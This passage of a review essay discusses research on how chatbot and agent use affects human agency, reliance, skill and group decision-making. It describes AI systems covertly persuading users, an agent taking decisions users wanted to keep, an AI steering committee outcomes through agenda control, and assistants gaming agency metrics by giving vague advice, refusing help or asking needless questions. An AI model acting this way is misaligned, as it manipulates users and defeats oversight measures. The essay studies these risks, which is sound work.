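Some randomised trials last for weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

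The type of chatbot and conversation mattered less than how long people used the chatbot. Those who used it most ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants decided for themselves how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The fractions experiments had the same problem, since the people who later did worst had chosen to ask for direct answers. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of use harmed or helped people overall.

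The three-week trial of flattering AI by Ibrahim and colleagues is easier to interpret, because they randomly assigned how flattering each person's chatbot was. The effects were small, about 0.2 standard deviations. Together, the two trials suggest that a chatbot's design has modest effects over a few weeks, and that much of the gap between heavy and light users may have other causes.

Sharma and colleagues cite two further randomised trials of sustained use, and neither found lasting benefits for psychological health or well-being. In one of them, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues found that people followed the advice but were no happier for it. This agrees with laboratory evidence that people act on AI advice, and extends it to their own lives. It is evidence that people rely on AI, but not that they rely on it too much, because advice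 can be sensible without making anyone happier.

All these trials provide more evidence about mood, relationships and attachment than about agency. A person can become fond of a chatbot and still be able to make decisions without it. Such a trial could measure that ability directly by ending with a withdrawal test, in which participants make a few real decisions without the chatbot.

### Doctors and developers without AI

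The closest thing to a withdrawal test in a workplace comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system but still did some colonoscopies without it.

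In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without AI. If the two groups of patients were similar, doctors missed about a fifth of the patients they would previously have identified.

The study's main weakness is that it compares the same centres at two different times instead of randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for three months. The patients, the workload or the time available for each examination could also have changed. Including centres that introduced the AI later would have shown whether detection also fell where doctors had not yet used it.

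The result is in the same direction as most of the laboratory withdrawal tests, and the gap in the second fractions experiment was also 6 points. But the two losses may be different, because people practising fractions with an assistant missed a chance to improve, whereas these doctors were already experienced. If the AI caused the fall, the doctors lost skill they already had, or stopped looking as carefully, within months. The laboratory tests don't show that this happens, so they can't confirm the concern that the colonoscopy study raises.

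Researchers may find such tests harder to run as people grow used to AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how AI affects software developers' speed by randomly choosing which tasks they may use it for. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR reported that developers had become reluctant to take part because they would have to do some of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

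Developers who refuse to work without AI may still be able to. They may refuse because AI now saves them a great deal of time on many tasks, and because METR had cut the pay it offered. Shen and Tamkin had a similar problem when people in their control group used AI anyway. People were reluctant to give up AI in both the laboratory and the workplace, but neither result distinguishes reluctance from inability. Offering more money could help, because a developer who turns down $50 an hour but accepts $150 is willing to work without AI if paid enough.

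The reluctance also biases any withdrawal test at work, because the people most affected would be the least likely to take part. Suppose 50 of 100 developers have lost skills and would work 30 per cent more slowly without AI than if they had never used it. The other 50 have lost nothing, so the average slowdown is 15 per cent. If 40 of the 50 who have lost skills refuse to take part, the average among the remaining 60 developers is only 5 per cent.

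### The gains people report

The interviews by Beacock and colleagues cover whether AI helps people attempt things they would not have tried before, which these tests mostly leave out. One parent in Singapore had known nothing about support for children with autism. With a chatbot's help, the parent learned enough to judge the expertise of their son's clinicians, and no longer felt out of control. A flight attendant in Germany said that AI had helped her make music and become a DJ. An American business owner credited a chatbot with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. If they are right that AI made the difference, these people gained options and goals that a test of unaided arithmetic would not measure.

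Such gains also help explain why people put up with errors. The business owner's chatbot was supposed to prepare a presentation for investors, repeatedly said it was nearly done, and failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot because she thought its help had far outweighed the failure. That is a reasonable way to decide whether to keep a tool, but it doesn't protect anyone from the next mistake. A German lawyer in the study said wrong results could be so believable that she struggled to tell them from right ones. That matches the laboratory finding that people are poor at distinguishing good AI advice from bad.

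People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR trial, published in 2025, experienced developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much they help. Pupils in Turkey who used the ordinary assistant didn't notice that they had learned less. A participant's feeling that AI helps them think more clearly is therefore weak evidence that it does.

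Concrete outcomes are better evidence than users' feelings. One American fixed a broken door after a chatbot identified a part from his photo, but he might have found the answer with a search engine. The study also left out anyone who had tried a chatbot, gained nothing and stopped.

A trial could test these accounts by asking people who don't yet use a chatbot what they hope to do in the next year, then giving a chatbot to a random half of them. If, a year later, that half had started more of their planned projects than the other half, or taken up more worthwhile ones they hadn't thought of before, the chatbot would have added to their agency. Taking it away for a week would then show which of those projects they could continue alone.

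## What laboratory measures miss

A year-long trial would avoid many faults of short experiments, but its designers would still have to choose what to measure. Some problems remain however well researchers design a single study. Different measures of agency often disagree, short-term effects don't scale up in any simple way, and assistants keep changing. Measures of individuals miss what happens to groups, and a measure can stop working once companies train assistants to score well on it.

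### Whether the measures agree

If felt control, trust, reliance and unaided skill reflected one underlying thing, a person's score on one would help predict their scores on the others. A few studies have measured several of these in the same people.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 628 people choose the best exercise for fictional characters. Participants made five choices alone, then 14 mostly with an AI that was right 71 per cent of the time, and then five more alone. They also rated their autonomy, competence and connection with the AI, which included trust.

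Three other studies compared different pairs of measures. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* measured both intentional binding and ratings in 78 people who pressed keys that caused tones. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked facts with an AI's help. In the board-game experiment, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, players rated how well they had done without help.

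| Task | Measures compared | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing exercises | Felt autonomy and over-reliance | −0.15 |
| Choosing exercises | Connection with the AI and over-reliance | 0.22 |
| Choosing exercises | Felt autonomy or competence and learning | None found |
| Causing tones | Binding and rated control | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Checking facts | Stated trust and following the AI | 0.43 |
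| Board game | Rated success and unaided score | 0.41 |

A correlation of −0.15 means that felt autonomy accounts for only about 2 per cent of the differences in over-reliance (0.15² ≈ 0.02). Noisy measures can make a link look weaker than it is, and the learning score was based on only ten questions. But suppose the true correlation between felt competence and learning were 0.5, with 80 per cent of the variation in competence ratings and 30 per cent of the variation in learning scores real rather than chance. The expected measured correlation would still be 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.24, which would be easy to detect among the more than 500 people who used the AI.

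The group averages for felt autonomy and unaided skill also conflict. People who worked without AI felt more autonomous than people who made a choice and then read why the AI's choice was better. But after adjustment for earlier scores, the group with AI got 43 per cent of the final unaided questions right, against 32 per cent for the group without it. A trial that measured only one of these outcomes would have favoured a different condition depending on which one it measured.

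The two stronger correlations in the table can also be misleading. Across all participants in the fact-checking study, people who trusted the AI more also followed it more, but the correlation was negative within each of the three groups with separately reported figures (−0.35, −0.35 and −0.17, though the last could be due to chance). This can happen when groups that trust the AI more on average also follow it more. In the board game, players who had used the AI rated their later unaided success higher than players who hadn't, despite having no reliable advantage. The ratings helped to distinguish good players from bad ones but were misleading about how much the AI had helped them.

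*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports much higher correlations, from 0.80 to 0.95, between trust and switching to the AI's answer. But it first averaged people's decisions at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. The result shows that trust and reliance rise together on average, but not that a researcher could infer one person's reliance from their stated trust.

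People's actions can also differ from what they say. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a persuasion strategy's effect on support for a petition didn't predict its effect on how many people signed it. Researchers should therefore report each measure separately, because a single "agency score" could rise even if the most important measure in it fell.

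Experiments are still the best way to discover such disagreements. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that conversation records mostly don't show what users believe or later decide, and Fan argues that they mostly don't show whether users are getting better at working alone.

### Artificial tasks and real decisions

Results from an artificial task can differ from results on the decision it is meant to represent. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with pictures of meals and an AI that judged whether they were high in fat. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, a common "proxy task" in research on AI explanations. In the other, 102 people decided for themselves whether the meals were high in fat, most of them with the AI's help. The AI's explanations either showed similar meals or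 listed the ingredients it had recognised.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust when predicting the AI (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when judging meals (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI was right (per cent) | 78 | 81 |
| Correct when the AI was wrong (per cent) | 63 | 48 |

Contrary to the proxy task's result, people who judged the meals themselves trusted the ingredient lists more. Yet the ingredient lists made them worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Overall accuracy was about the same with both kinds of explanation, so the trust ratings were misleading mainly about over-reliance. Only 65 people saw explanations while judging meals, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

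Buçinca, Lin and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI forces people to study its explanations, while people making a decision can skip them. When they asked 11 more people to judge meals while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. Thinking aloud is a standard research method, but it may have made these people think harder and so changed the behavior being studied.

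The later exercise study also found that ratings are a poor substitute for measuring performance. People who felt more connected with the AI were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.26) because their trust helped them when the AI was right, but they also followed more of its mistakes.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared a typical laboratory conversation with ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot platform. For eight weeks, some people's chatbot covertly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

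The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved them by 0.034. One reason for the gap is that 40 per cent of the people assigned to quiet persuasion never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added prompts about economics to everyone's home page. But even if the whole effect fell on the other 60 per cent, their opinions moved by only 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations. The quiet chatbot also raised the subject only in passing, and the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, when it was probably strongest.

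The tenfold gap doesn't apply to every laboratory finding. People rarely discuss basic income with a chatbot, but Ruth asks hers about difficult messages all the time, so an assistant that flatters her would have plenty of chances to do so. The open conversation also measured how far a chatbot can change people's views once they are discussing the subject, which the eight weeks of quiet persuasion couldn't measure.

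### From ten minutes to a year

Liu and colleagues found lower unaided scores after 10 to 15 minutes with an assistant, and ask what prolonged use might do. The effect of a single session isn't enough to calculate this. Suppose one session lowers a person's unaided score by 0.1 points out of 100. A year of daily sessions would lower it by 365 × 0.1 = 36.5 points only if every session did the same damage and none of it wore off.

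| What happens to the loss | After 1 session | After 10 | After 365 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It adds up unchanged | 0.1 | 1.0 | 36.5 |
| Half wears off before each new session | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| It levels off at 5 points | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| Each session does 0.2 per cent more damage than the last | 0.1 | 1.0 | 53.7 |

No single-session experiment could distinguish these four patterns. Even after ten sessions, three of them are within 0.1 points of each other. By the end of the year, those three range from 5 to 54 points.

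Real effects have followed several of these patterns. Persuasion mostly fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) followed 31 people for 28 days as they used an AI system meant to encourage exercise, and found early acceleration followed by a plateau.

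Two effects of the same assistant can also move in opposite directions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials with 3,534 people, some of whom spent four weeks using models adjusted to be relationship-seeking. These people enjoyed the models less over time but became more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session would have measured enjoyment at its highest and missed the growing attachment. Researchers could not have predicted the effect of a strongly relationship-seeking model by extrapolating from weaker ones, because moderately relationship-seeking models produced the most attachment.

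People can become more attached to AI without reporting a measurable increase in dependence. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) found this among people who spent five weeks using AI for social and emotional purposes.

Whether over-reliance fades with experience depends on what people learn about the AI's mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people five conversations with an assistant about reasoning questions. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a record of bad advice persuaded them 21 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for one with a record of good advice. Without that feedback, the assistant with the bad record persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the one with the good record 38 per cent. Ruth may never learn whether her assistant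 judged her sister correctly, so a year of using it might not make her more careful.

There is much less evidence on unaided ability over months. In a study described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, people were tested on new items just after using AI, and their accuracy declined over several weeks, but the study had no comparison group without AI. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) lists dropout and the effects of being observed as problems with longer trials. Short trials can make a tool look better because it is new, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns.

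Watching people for longer wouldn't by itself show whether AI reduces their agency, because they choose how much they use it. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, heavier users had worse outcomes, but *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that the trial's updated report found no significant effects of the types of chatbot and conversation participants were assigned.

### From answers to actions

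Most of the experiments so far have studied chatbots that give answers, but companies now also sell agents. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* defines these as systems that can independently pursue long, complex sequences of actions towards a goal. A personal agent might browse the web, send email and buy things for its user.

Suppose Ruth tells an agent to settle the dispute over her deposit. It reads her tenancy agreement, writes to her landlord, rejects an offer of £200, accepts £260 and reports that the matter is closed. Researchers can't calculate her weight of advice, because she gave no first answer, received no advice and made no final choice. In the experiment where an assistant altered people's cancellation letters, participants could read the letter before sending it, but an agent could have sent it without showing it to them.

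People can also score well on measures of judgement while making few of the decisions. If a task involves 40 choices and the agent asks Ruth about two, she may consider both carefully and get a perfect score, although she made only 5 per cent of the choices. That percentage isn't a good measure either, because most of the 40 may be trivial. Researchers could instead ask people beforehand which decisions they want to keep. If Ruth names five, including the lowest sum she will accept, and the agent consults her on only two of them, it has taken three decisions that she wanted to make.

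A withdrawal test would also need to change. Ruth might write excellent letters unaided and still be unable to take over halfway through the negotiation, because she doesn't know what the agent has already conceded. The test should stop the agent in the middle of a task and check whether she can find out what it has done, reverse it and continue.

Older experiments can still be useful for studying agents. People who had a reason to check a chatbot's answers caught more mistakes, and the same may be true of an agent's actions. Laboratory experiments can also test one feature at a time, such as whether an agent asks before spending money. Records of ordinary use would show people handing over more tasks as agents improve, but not whether they had stopped caring, found checking too hard or sensibly concluded that the agent was better.

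### Collective loss

People can each keep their abilities while losing control over what they decide together. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model this using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND. A "decisive coalition" is a group whose members can settle an outcome if they agree. It is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many humans and AIs they contain.

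Suppose Ruth sits on a tenants' committee with 11 seats, where six votes win. Busy members begin handing their votes to AI agents, which all run on the same model and always vote alike.

| Seats held by agents | Seats held by humans | How humans can win without the agents | Humans the agents need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11 | Any six agree | – |
| 3 | 8 | Any six agree | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | All six agree | 1 |
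| 6 | 5 | They can't | 0 |

When the sixth member hands over a vote, the agents can win without any human's vote, and the remaining five people can't win even if they all agree. Yet all 11 people might do well on every personal test, such as forming their own opinions, spotting bad advice and writing a motion without help. The five who still vote might truthfully say they fully control their votes. The committee has reached what Moon and Boudreaux describe as the end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything.

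The example depends on the agents voting alike. If they voted independently, human votes would often decide the result. If each agent followed its member's instructions, members would still be deciding through their agents. And if members can take their seats back, humans become necessary again as soon as one member does, so Moon and Boudreaux recommend checking whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, as well as counting who makes the decisions now.

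An AI can also control decisions without voting, by choosing what people vote on. Moon and Boudreaux call this "agenda control". For example, all 11 members might keep their votes while an AI sets the order in which they vote on three projects.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Roof | Lift | Garden |
| 4 | Lift | Garden | Roof |
| 3 | Garden | Roof | Lift |

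The roof beats the lift by 7 votes to 4, the lift beats the garden by 8 to 3, and the garden beats the roof by 7 to 4. If the first vote is between the roof and the lift, the roof wins and then loses to the garden. If the first vote is between the lift and the garden, the lift wins and then loses to the roof. If the first vote is between the garden and the roof, the garden wins and then loses to the lift. The AI can therefore get whichever project it wants by choosing the order of the votes, although only humans vote and they all vote freely. The order wouldn't matter if one project beat both of the others, but the AI could still leave that project off the ballot.

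In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says that each decision to delegate might make perfect sense, while millions of them leave no human "really deciding anything". He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making. Their model will be harder to apply outside a committee, because few workplaces have written rules about who can outvote whom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that individual losses of autonomy could build up into wider social harm, but calls this possibility "highly speculative" and notes that methods for measuring it are lacking.

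An ordinary randomised trial can also miss a collective loss that both groups share. MIT's Shaping the Future of Work initiative describes a model in which accurate AI gives people good information but discourages them from learning for themselves, which erodes the general knowledge that everyone draws on. If this harmed AI users and non-users equally, comparing them would show no harm.

Researchers can partly avoid this by randomising whole groups. They could give voting agents to half of 200 committees, then check how often the result would have been different if every human had voted the other way. Researchers can use the formal model to work out what follows once people delegate their votes, but they would need an experiment like this to learn how many votes people hand over and whether they ever take them back.

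### Training assistants on the measures

Companies may eventually train assistants to score well on tests of agency. The scores would then become less trustworthy, because training rewards anything that raises them, including behaviour that doesn't help anyone.

| Training target | How an assistant could raise its score without helping |
| --- | --- |
| People feel in control | Offer choices that make no difference |
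| People follow fewer wrong answers | Give advice too vague to follow |
| People do well once the assistant is gone | Refuse to help, so they practise alone |
| The assistant asks clarifying questions | Ask questions whose answers it doesn't need |

For example, Ruth asks an assistant for a two-line reply to her landlord's offer. It first asks what tone, greeting, length and sign-off she prefers. Each question seems to respect her autonomy, but by the fourth she tells it to decide for itself, and it never asks whether she wants to accept the offer.

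In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small language model to predict what a person would say next in a conversation, with an AI judge scoring its attempts. The scores rose throughout training, but the model got worse at predicting real replies. Human raters preferred the original model's lines to the real ones 36.5 per cent of the time but never preferred the trained model's, which were wordy and full of needless affirmations. The experiment wasn't about autonomy, but *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* also uses an AI judge, so an assistant trained on its scores could likewise score higher while getting worse at supporting human agency.

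*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that reward hacking is a structural consequence of training capable models on proxies. But it doesn't always spoil the result. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewarded a model based on both when it asked clarifying questions and what it asked. The trained model completed more tasks, in shorter conversations. A reward for every question would be much easier to exploit.

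Experiments with people can show whether training has made a measure unreliable, provided that companies don't train on the results. Researchers could randomly give people either an assistant trained to score well on clarifying questions or the same assistant without that training. Before using the assistant to write a letter, everyone would write down what they wanted the letter to achieve. If the trained assistant asked three times as many questions but its letters matched people's aims no better, its higher score would not be evidence that people had more agency.
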